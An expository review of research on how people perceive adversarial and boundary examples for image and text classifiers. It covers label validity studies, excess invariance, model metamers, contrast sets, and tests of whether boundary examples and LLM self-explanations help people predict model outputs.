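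Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. They suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. These suspicion rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.05, which is within the range found for altered pictures.

The averages don't show the large differences between attacks. The last column gives participants' ratings of how well the altered reviews kept the original meaning, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (fully). Participants saw the original and altered reviews together.

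| Attack | Original label given | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

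For the first four attacks, labelling accuracy did not differ reliably from accuracy on the originals. For the last two, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet these attacks were among the least suspected. BAE and CLARE choose replacements using a language model that fills in blanks with words that fit the sentence. "Terrible" fits a film review as well as "wonderful", so the altered text can read smoothly but mean the opposite of the original.

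With only two labels, anyone who rejects the original label has to pick the one that the fooled model gave. In 28.1% of answers on altered reviews, then, the reader sided with the model. Not all of this is the attack's doing, since readers also rejected the label of 11.2% of the originals. If an attack either leaves a review intact or reverses its sentiment, the share it reverses is

(0.888 − 0.719) / (0.888 − 0.112) = 0.22

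If the alteration leaves readers guessing instead of reversing the sentiment, the 0.112 becomes 0.5 and the share rises to 0.44. The experiment does not show which happened more often. The model's new answer is correct for reviews whose sentiment was reversed, but reviews that leave readers guessing have no correct answer.

The perturbation budget for text is usually the number of words replaced. Dyrmishi et al. found that this number had no measurable effect on validity (whether people still give the text its original label). Reviews with more replacements were, however, less clear and drew more suspicion. Replacing ten words with synonyms may only make a review clumsy, even though a single replacement can reverse its meaning. A tighter budget would therefore make altered reviews look more natural without making them more valid.

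Automatic checks were also a poor substitute for readers in this study. Participants said 40.6% of the altered reviews had grammatical errors that the originals lacked, but a grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. The study covers one task in one language. The researchers also chose reviews evenly across perturbation sizes, so heavily altered reviews may be more common in the study than in practice. This would probably affect the suspicion figures more than the labels.

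### Searching for the boundary to test software

Software engineers test a program near the limits of what it should handle, because mistakes cluster there. For a classifier, they look for inputs near the decision boundary that the program could reasonably be expected to get right. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduces DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it gets wrong.

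For handwritten digits, DeepJanus works as follows:

1. It converts a digit into a line drawing made of smooth curves, whose shape depends on a few control points.
2. It makes two slightly different versions by moving control points, and turns both back into pixels for the classifier.
3. An evolutionary search keeps pairs whose members are close to each other and lie near or across the boundary. It also favours pairs unlike those already found, so that the results cover as much of the boundary as possible.

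Because the search moves curves rather than single pixels, the results still look like pen strokes. Riccio and Tonella ran it on a good classifier, with 99.1% accuracy on ordinary digits, and on a poorly trained one, with 84.3%. They took 90 digits that each classifier had misclassified and asked 20 people which digit each picture showed, with one person judging each picture. People gave the original digit for 69 of the 90 from the good classifier and 82 of the 90 from the poor one. They were also much less confident about the digits from the good classifier, even when they read them correctly.

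These results fit the idea that a better classifier fails closer to the point where people start to have trouble. But people could still read about three quarters of the digits that the good classifier got wrong, so its boundary differed from theirs.

In a separate test, two people compared a digit from each classifier and chose the one that was easier to recognise. When both made the same choice, they picked the poor classifier's digit 95% of the time. Riccio and Tonella also generated roads on which a simulated self-driving car left its lane. When both people agreed on which road looked easier to drive, they picked the worse driving system's road 89% of the time. So people can tell the better system from the worse one by how hard its failures look. But they chose between two examples and did not have to predict what either system would do.

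Mimicry, the tool that *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* introduced in 2024, looks for single images on which two classes tie. It uses an image generator that represents each picture as several layers of numbers. The early layers control shape and the last ones mostly colour. Mimicry starts from a picture of one class, notes the classifier's second choice, and generates a picture of that second class. It then mixes the two, layer by layer:

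new layer = κ · (layer of the original) + (1 − κ) · (layer of the second picture)

Each layer has its own κ, so the result can have the shape of a car and the colours of a truck. An evolutionary search adjusts the values of κ until the classifier's probabilities for the two classes are nearly equal.

About 20 people per collection then looked at ten of these images and ticked every class they could recognise, or none:

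| Collection | Original class | Second class | Any listed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| clothing | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| house numbers | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 19% | 6% | 71% |

People split almost evenly between the two classes on the handwritten digits, which is close to what would happen if people and the model shared a boundary. But the averages would look the same if half of the images clearly showed one digit and half clearly showed the other. For comparison, people in the same study saw the original digit in 69% of DeepJanus's images and the second digit in 9%.

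On ImageNet, most people recognised something, but usually neither of the two classes the classifier was undecided between. The generated images may explain this, since a blend of two animals need not look like either. The choice of classes may also have contributed, because the ten included three kinds of shark, two kinds of ray and a fish called a tench. Without scores for unaltered photographs, it is unclear how many participants could have told these apart anyway.

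### Automatic validity checks

Asking people about every test image is slow, so engineers have tried to automate the check. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five test generators and two automatic checkers with the judgments of 220 people. They call an image "valid" if people can assign it to any class in the task. This is looser than the meaning of validity elsewhere in this field, which also requires people to give the original class. Riccio and Tonella call that stricter condition label preservation.

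An altered image can still be recognisable as a digit without showing the original digit. Sinvad, a generator that adds random changes to a compressed version of a picture, turned house numbers showing a 5 into images that the classifier no longer labelled 5. Among the images whose two assessors agreed on whether they showed a digit, 90% did, but only 9% of these recognisable images still showed a 5. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of the recognisable house numbers kept their original digit. These figures exclude images on which the assessors disagreed, roughly a quarter to a third of the house numbers, so the true share of clear test images was lower.

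Both automatic checkers, SelfOracle and DAIV, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then redraws it. After training on the same pictures as the classifier, it redraws similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The checkers reject a picture if the redrawing is too poor. They differ mainly in how they set the limit. SelfOracle uses only the redrawing errors on the training pictures, while DAIV also uses a collection of unrelated pictures.

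The checkers agreed with people on an average of 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted so many of the images that a program that called every image valid would have agreed with them on an average of 88%. The checkers did worse than such a program on both kinds of digit. On ImageNet they called every image valid, so their 87% agreement there is just the share of images that people accepted.

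Both checkers made mistakes because they rely on an autoencoder, which measures whether a picture resembles the training data, not whether it still shows the same digit. A picture can look unusual and still be readable. One generator, DeepXplore, changed the black background of handwritten digits, which people can ignore. Of the 93 digits on which people agreed, they recognised 75. DAIV rejected 65 of those 75 and accepted all 18 that people had rejected. On house numbers, both checkers rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white drawings, though people recognised 46 of 76.

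### Effects on robustness scores and on the gap with people

Bartoldson's figures show how invalid inputs affect a comparison between people and a model. The second column leaves out the 727 invalid photographs:

| | All 10,000 photographs | Without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| model | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| people, estimated | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| difference | 16.8 points | 17.0 points |

If we assume that people would label every photograph correctly, the gap between people and the model is 26 points. When people are tested on the same photographs, the gap is about 17 points. Removing the invalid photographs then raises both scores by about 6 points, so the gap barely changes. Invalid inputs therefore exaggerate the gap much more when researchers use the original labels in place of human answers than when they test people. Most of the model's shortfall on these photographs is real, at least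 by the judgment of three raters.

The corrected score of 79.5% may be slightly too high, because Bartoldson's team looked for invalid photographs only among the model's failures, and removing failures can only raise a score. If 5% of the model's 7,371 successes were also invalid, the corrected score would be 78.6%.

A model can still be wrong on an invalid input. If an attack turns a 5 into something that people read as a 1, a classifier that answers "1" agrees with people, but one that answers "7" is wrong. A test that records only the loss of the original label treats both cases alike. If the picture shows nothing clear, no answer is right. Comparing the model's answer with people's new answer separates these cases. Golan's team and Reznik's team made such comparisons in separate studies of controversial stimuli, which have no original label.

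A benchmark that relies on the original labels can also count a mistake as robustness, for example when an attack has changed a horse into a deer for people and the model still answers "horse". Adversarial training may encourage such mistakes. Preliminary results from Bartoldson's team indicate that the attacks used in training also produce pictures that people would no longer give the original label, and the model then learns to keep that label.

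## Changes that people see and models ignore

An ordinary attack looks for a small change that switches a model's answer while people still see the same thing. The reverse can also happen, as when people see that a 3 has become a 5 but the model still answers "3". A model has excess invariance if its answer stays the same when the input changes in ways that matter to people.

### Training a model to ignore too much

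Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that adversarial training can cause excess invariance. They call an altered picture an invariance adversarial example if it lies within the perturbation budget and the model gives it the same label as the original, but people give it a different one. Without the budget, any mistake would qualify, since an ordinary 8 that a model labels "3" could count as a heavily altered 3.

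Norms do not measure similarity as people do. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose that moving the same 3 slightly to one side changes 60 pixels. No fixed pixel budget can then guarantee that a model reads both changed images correctly. A model trained to withstand 15 changed pixels may still misread the shifted 3, and a model that withstands 60 must also call the 5 a "3", because the 5 is only 20 pixels away from the original 3.

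A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. Under a perfect measure, pictures of the same class would always be closer together than pictures of different classes, so a program could label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the closest labelled picture.

The test of this argument used a program that altered each of 100 handwritten digits to look more like the closest training digit of another class. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table counts an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new digit. The last two columns cover only digits that people relabelled, and show how often each model gave the new label.

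| Change allowed | People agreed on a new digit | Standard model agreed with people | Model trained to withstand 0.3 agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| a limited number of pixels, about 26 on average | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The samples are small, and the 33% and 0% in the second row represent about 7 and 0 of 21 digits. But all five robust models in the study agreed with people less often than the standard model did, for each kind of change. In a further series of models, training against larger perturbations reduced agreement, and even perturbation budgets below 0.1 had some effect.

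The clearest example is a certified model, which comes with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test digits are correct and stay the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by that much, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. People agreed on a new digit for 88% of these, and the model matched people's labels on 12%, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, which is often wrong after these changes.

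Excess invariance may not lower a model's accuracy on ordinary test digits. The standard digit collection contains centred, cleaned-up digits and few in-between shapes, so a model can ignore the differences between a 3 and an altered 3 without being penalised. It can also rely on crude features that survive large perturbations, such as having many bright pixels, which predicts an 8 in this collection but does not define one. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the standard model.

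These budgets are much larger than those normally used for photographs. A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, while robust photograph classifiers usually train at 4/255 or 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no model could withstand such large changes on other pictures. But there are signs of the same problem at smaller budgets. One of the invalid training pictures from Bartoldson and colleagues could pass for a dog, a horse or a blend of the two.

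### From a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for excess invariance in ImageNet classifiers. They started with a photograph of a goose and changed it towards one of a Scottish terrier while keeping the model's confidence in "goose" high. At each step, they took the difference between the current picture and the terrier, removed the part along the gradient, and moved a little way along the rest. A small step at right angles to the gradient barely changes the model's confidence, and in a space of 150,528 dimensions nearly every direction is at right angles to the gradient. They then made a small correction to restore any lost confidence.

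For a standard ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of only 2/255, and the model was still confident in the starting class. Nobody tested people on these pictures, but a picture of a terrier changed this little should still look like a terrier.

Taken alone, the final picture is an ordinary adversarial example, a terrier with a faint perturbation that makes the model answer "goose". Whether the model is too sensitive or too invariant depends on which photograph one starts from. The new finding is that the model's confidence in the starting class averaged 96% along the straight line from the starting photograph to the final picture. But with ordinary targeted attacks, confidence in the target class typically fell almost to zero between a real photograph of that class and the adversarial picture. A model's region for "goose" therefore extends without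 a break to pictures that people would call terriers.

These results give mixed support to the idea that adversarial training makes photograph classifiers more invariant. The researchers also measured confidence on blends of a starting photograph with two of the final pictures. Average confidence in the starting class was 56% for the standard ResNet-50 and 83% for a robust one. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, it was 68% for the standard model and 59% for the robust one.

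### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same response as another input at some stage of a model, though the two may look quite different to a person.

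They made a metamer for each photograph and each stage as follows:

1. They ran the photograph through the network and recorded the responses A at the chosen stage.
2. They started a new picture from random noise and recorded its responses A′ at the same stage.
3. Over 24,000 steps, they followed the gradient to change the picture, not the network, so that the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖ shrank.
4. They kept the result only if the responses matched far better than those of random pairs of photographs and the network gave both pictures the same label.

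Each stage of the network receives only the output of the previous one. If a stage keeps only the sum of two pixel values, then 3 and 5 give the same result as 4 and 4, and no later stage can distinguish them. A metamer that matches at one stage therefore matches at all later ones, including the final answer. Late stages usually retain less information about the image, so metamers matched there can vary more in appearance.

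About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose among 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. If people ignored everything the network ignores, they should recognise the metamers about as well as the photographs.

For all ten standard networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers look like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results. The same happened with speech, where listeners chose among 793 words.

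Adversarial training made the metamers of vision networks easier for people to recognise in every case tested, though metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. Forcing the metamers of a standard network to be smooth helped, but less than adversarial training did.

This result and the one on digits, where robust training made models ignore more of what people see, can both be true because the two tests examine different inputs. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to a real digit, chosen to alter its class, while Feather's group started from noise and allowed any change that preserved the network's responses. Adversarial training could stop a network from classifying many meaningless patterns as a bear and still make it ignore small, meaningful changes to a bear.

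More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could be due to chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but a supervisor cannot tell from a network's robustness score how much of what the network ignores would also be ignored by people.

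Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from standard networks, and they tended to succeed on the same sets of metamers as people did. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that late-stage metamers can be recognisable when they match several networks at once, but not when they match only one.

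The results also depend on how researchers search for metamers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find other pictures that standard networks treat alike at late stages. These were further from the original photographs than metamers are, but other networks recognised them far more often. Metamers prove that a network accepts some unrecognisable pictures, but they are not a fair sample of everything it accepts. Passing the metamer test would also prove little, as Feather and colleagues point out, because a program that simply copied its input would pass.

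When Salvatore and colleagues ran their search from random noise on the most robust CIFAR-10 models, the pictures it found for one class varied along about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Most of the pictures looked like noise, though a few from the most robust models looked like horses, dogs or deer. They also tested CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. The pictures it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied about as widely as those it matched to a string of random letters.

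### Small edits that change the right answer

A contrast set tests a model on clear inputs whose correct answers differ, unlike metamers and fooling images, in which people mostly see nothing recognisable. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test questions slightly so that the correct answer usually changed. For example, the statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions counts against the claim that uniforms should be worn, but supports the claim if "worn" is changed to "banned".

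The experts chose their edits without using a model's answers, so the edits do not target any one model's weaknesses. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

Gardner's group made contrast sets for ten collections, and the models of the time scored lower on the edited questions in all ten. On four of the collections, researchers who had not written the edits also tested themselves:

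| Task | People, original | People, edited | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews (IMDb) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| who or what a text refers to (Quoref) | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| applying a text to a new situation (ROPES) | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

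People's scores barely fell on three of the tasks, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder. The result on Quoref is less clear, because people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. The people tested were also experts on such questions, so ordinary readers might do worse.

The film reviews allow a rough estimate of excess invariance, because each has one edited version and only two possible labels. The model labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of cases. If the chosen originals were as easy as the rest of the test set, it labelled 93.8% of them correctly. On that assumption, in the other 16% of cases it labelled the original correctly but kept that label after an expert had reversed the review's sentiment.

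Experts can write only a few of the possible edits, so a good score on a contrast set does not prove that a model's boundary is in the right place. Low scores are more informative, and later models have also had them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven leading language models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating the memorised solution.

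Models can also be inconsistent because they make the opposite mistake, reacting to changes that they should ignore. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used rewordings that keep the logic the same, such as the passive voice and the contrapositive. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the 350 groups of rewordings. The reasoning model o4-mini was consistent on 96.9%.

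### Large changes that leave the answer alone

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack. The altered picture x′ must be at least a set distance from the original x, and the model must still give the correct label y:

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

The search lowers the model's loss for the correct class and moves the picture away again whenever it comes closer to the original than ε. Borji attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used a separately trained VGG-11 as a stand-in for human viewers. Five people also took part in a pilot and could answer "cannot tell".

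As a control, Borji added random noise to each photograph, scaled to the same Euclidean length as the attack's change to it. If the attack harmed recognition only because of the size of its change, noise of the same size should harm recognition about as much.

| Euclidean distance | ResNet-18, attack | VGG-11, attack | VGG-11, noise | Five people, attack | Five people, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
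| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

At the largest distance, a root-mean-square change of about 74/255, objects dissolve into coloured noise. The attacked model's confidence stayed near 100%. Its accuracy was perfect partly because Borji analysed only pictures that kept their label, but the attack almost always succeeded.

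The human data are very limited. The five people gave 260 judgements, only 12 of them on attacked pictures at the largest distance. One of those 12 was right and ten were "cannot tell". If those ten had been random guesses among the ten classes, the expected score would have been about 17% instead of 8%. That is still far below the model's 100%, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

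The random noise harmed VGG-11's recognition much more than the attack did, so the attack left some evidence of the object that another network could use. Borji takes this to mean that loss of signal alone does not explain the gap. However, a change of this size is enough to explain why VGG-11 fails. The attacked model's success still needs explaining, and the likely reason is that the search kept or added whatever features that model uses to recognize the class. In the pilot, the difference between noise and attack was too small to be reliable.

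The comparison also gave a different result on larger photographs. At a distance of 100, CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked pictures and 61% of the noisy ones, so the attack did more harm than the noise. There was hardly any gap with handwritten digits, because a second network still recognised 94% of the most heavily altered ones.

Adversarial training gave no protection. A model with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks still gave the same answer for every picture at the largest distance. This is unsurprising, because adversarial training teaches a model to keep the correct label near a photograph, not to change that label when the object disappears.

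A model's confidence therefore does not show that it is responding to what a person sees in an input. Two standard detectors, which use the model's output scores to look for unusual inputs, flagged none of Borji's CIFAR-10 pictures. A third detector, which compared the model's internal responses to the pictures with its responses to ordinary photographs, flagged all of them, but it flagged none once the attack also kept the internal responses close to normal. Someone who relies on any of these signals could get the label "ship" with high confidence and no warning for a picture in which nobody can see a ship.

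## Whether boundary examples help people predict a model

A model can be confident when it is wrong, so people who rely on it need another way to anticipate its answers. One proposal is to show them examples from both sides of the decision boundary. Researchers test such explanations by asking people to predict the model's outputs with and without them.

The test inputs are either new ones (forward simulation) or edited versions of inputs whose answers the person has seen (counterfactual simulation). For edited inputs, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the comparison that isolates the effect of an explanation e, where x is the original input, y the model's answer to it and x′ the edited input:

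without the explanation: prediction = P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

The simulator, P, is the person or model that makes the prediction. The explanation helps if P is right more often with it than without it. Many recent studies use language models as simulators because they cost less than people, but their results can differ greatly from people's.

### What the smallest change can teach

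A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input for which the model gives a different answer. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that an income $10,000 higher would have secured the loan. The usual search looks for the input c that minimises

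loss(f(c), desired answer) + |x − c|

The first term pushes c towards the desired answer, and the second keeps it close to the original x. Mothilal and colleagues point out that such an example is always true of the model because it includes the model's actual output. An explanation that approximates the model can be wrong.

In a simple model, one small change can reveal the whole boundary. Suppose a lender's program computes 3 × income + 1 × years in work, in suitable units, subtracts a constant, and approves the loan if the result is above zero. For an applicant with a score of −2, the shortest route to the boundary by Euclidean distance is to raise income by 0.6 and years in work by 0.2. These changes are in the same three-to-one ratio as the weights, and someone who knows this ratio and one point on the boundary can work out the rest of the boundary. If the search instead minimises the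 sum of the changes, it raises only income, by 0.67, and the applicant learns only which feature matters more.

The altered panda photograph also fits the definition of a counterfactual explanation, but a person who sees it learns only that some invisible change makes the network classify it as a gibbon. This doesn't help them predict how the network will classify the next photograph.

One way to exclude such cases is to require that the altered input resemble real examples of the new class. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied this requirement in classifiers with two parts: a fixed encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers z, and a linear classifier that reads the list. They estimated two quantities for each input:

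distance to the boundary ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

support = distance from z to its 20th nearest example of the other class

Here g is the gap between the top two scores. If g is 2 and shrinks by 4 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 0.5 away. Support is strong when examples of the other class are close. Gemou and colleagues call a change of answer a supported flip if it ends near such examples, and an unsupported flip otherwise.

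They then searched for flips within a fixed distance of each z. On handwritten digits, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points between two encoders whose accuracy differed by about one point. Retraining only the linear classifier from a new random start also changed the success rate substantially, with little change in accuracy. Some of what people learn from a boundary example may therefore be specific to one training run, and they might have to relearn it when the developer retrains the model.

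Gemou and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know whether supported flips are easier to learn from. They measured support inside the encoder, so a person may not be able to see the change even when a flip is supported. For example, an attack might move the encoder's numbers for a panda photograph in among those for gibbons without visibly changing the photograph.

### A path of edits across the boundary

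Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested boundary examples on people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They used two small neural networks. One judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or negative, with 80.9% accuracy. The other judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83.5% accuracy. To explain an answer, they built a path from the input to the other side of the boundary:

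1. They made 10,000 altered versions of the input and kept those for which the network gave the opposite answer.
2. From these they chose the version with the fewest edited words or table entries. In a tie, they took the one that the network represented most like the original.
3. They put the edits in order by repeatedly applying whichever remaining edit changed the gap between the two class scores least.
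4. They showed participants the original, each step along the path, and the score gap at each step. If the path had more than four steps, they showed only the last four.

This order tends to leave the most influential edits until last, so a participant can see which one finally tips the answer.

The network rated this review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The path of edits to a negative answer replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique". Participants then had to predict the network's answer for a different edit, which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The network rated this version as negative. After participants had seen one of the study's five types of explanation, only 7 of 13 responses were right, and none of the types improved on the score from before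 the explanations. The path shows one set of edits that changes the network's answer, but a reader can't tell from it whether "teary" and "devoid" would change the answer too.

Among the other methods, LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input and lists five features with their weights. Anchor gives a rule, for example that the answer will very probably stay positive as long as "bittersweet" is present. The prototype method uses a separate network that classifies an input by its resemblance to stored examples, and shows the closest one. A composite explanation combined all four methods.

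### Measuring people before and after

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the network's answers. They then predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the network's answers to the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with its correct label, the network's answer and an edited version of the input. They predicted the network's answer to each edited version twice, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

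Hase and Bansal kept the inputs they explained separate from those on which people had to predict the model's output. Some earlier studies did not, so an explanation could reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability.

They also balanced the inputs so that people could not score well just by knowing the correct labels. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, equally often in each direction, so someone who always gives the correct label scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the network's answer, so always predicting "no change" also scores 50%.

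The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with different data and a different explanation. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 2,166 responses from 39 tests, or about four tests for each combination of data and explanation.

The study attributes any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but no group took the second round without them. The measured change may therefore also reflect practice, which could have raised second-round scores, or tiredness, which could have lowered them.

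### What the intervals leave open

The table shows the results for the boundary path, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows and the last two rows split the same 412 responses in different ways. The scores from before the explanations are averaged over all participants, whichever explanation they saw later.

| Responses | Accuracy before | Change | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
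| film reviews | 62.7% | −1.9 points | −15.2 to +11.3 |
| census records | 70.7% | +5.3 points | −4.8 to +15.4 |
| forward test | 69.7% | −0.9 points | −12.8 to +11.0 |
| counterfactual test | 63.1% | +2.5 points | −9.1 to +14.1 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are too wide to show that boundary examples are useless. On census records, the path could have done anything from making people about 5 points worse to correcting about half of their mistakes. A gain of 20 points is implausible for either kind of data.

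The standard error for census records is about 5.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest true gain of 5.3 points, a study would need a standard error of about 1.9 points, which takes roughly seven times as much data.

Two of the other results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 points (interval 2.4 to 20.1), and the prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (interval 1.0 to 18.1). But Hase and Bansal tested five explanations in four groupings, or 20 comparisons. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would, on average, pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. So the evidence for these two methods is weaker than it looks, though better than the evidence for the boundary path.

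Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had answered as it did. The boundary path averaged 3.9 on reviews, tied with Anchor for the lowest rating, and 4.6 on census records. These ratings did not reliably predict who would be right in the counterfactual test. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on census records. A weak relationship is still possible, but such ratings could not replace a prediction test.

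### Simpler substitutes for the test

Mothilal and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour rule in place of a person. The rule gives any new input the label of the closest example it has. They gave it one original input and up to ten counterfactual examples, then tested it on 1,000 random inputs around the original. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the rule finds most of the inputs in the other class and rarely assigns that class to inputs outside it.

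On census data, with four counterfactual examples and test inputs close to the original, the rule scored 0.44 and LIME's linear model scored 0.19. Hase and Bansal used the same census collection and found that people gained more from LIME than from the boundary path. The difference between those two gains is well within the margin of error, and the two studies built their boundary examples differently, so the results don't contradict each other. But the test with people doesn't support the ranking that the rule produced.

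A nearest-neighbour rule can also learn from changes that people cannot see. If its only two examples are the original panda image and the altered one, it will put its boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the perturbation. If the network were linear and the perturbation were the shortest path across the network's boundary, the two boundaries would be parallel. The rule would then have learned nearly everything about the network's boundary from an altered image that teaches a person almost nothing. Mothilal and colleagues call a study with people the "gold-standard test" and leave it to future work.

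Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, did test people, but on a much easier task. They plotted points from a two-dimensional data set, coloured by the class that a linear model gave them, and asked 20 people with computer science experience to draw the line between the classes. They chose training examples whose removal would change the model's error most, rather than examples near the boundary. One version of their method also spread the points out to avoid near-duplicates.

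They scored each line by its cosine similarity to the true boundary, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Points shown | Influential and spread out | Influential only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Everyone drew nearly the right line when given ten spread-out points. When the ten points were chosen only for influence, the scores varied so much that most lines must have been either nearly right or sloping the wrong way. People can therefore find a straight boundary from a few well-chosen examples if they can see the whole input space at once. Film reviews and photographs have far too many dimensions to plot, so we can infer little about them from this result.

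### When a language model explains itself

More recent studies use the same kind of test on explanations that language models write about their own answers. People still predict what happens after an edit, although these explanations are not boundary examples. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 model) and an edited follow-up question. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

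People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth give no interval for the change in accuracy, but a 2-point difference between two sets of 700 answers could easily be due to chance. People's accuracy fell by 2 points on one of the seven types of follow-up and did not change on another, although the abstract says that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and models.

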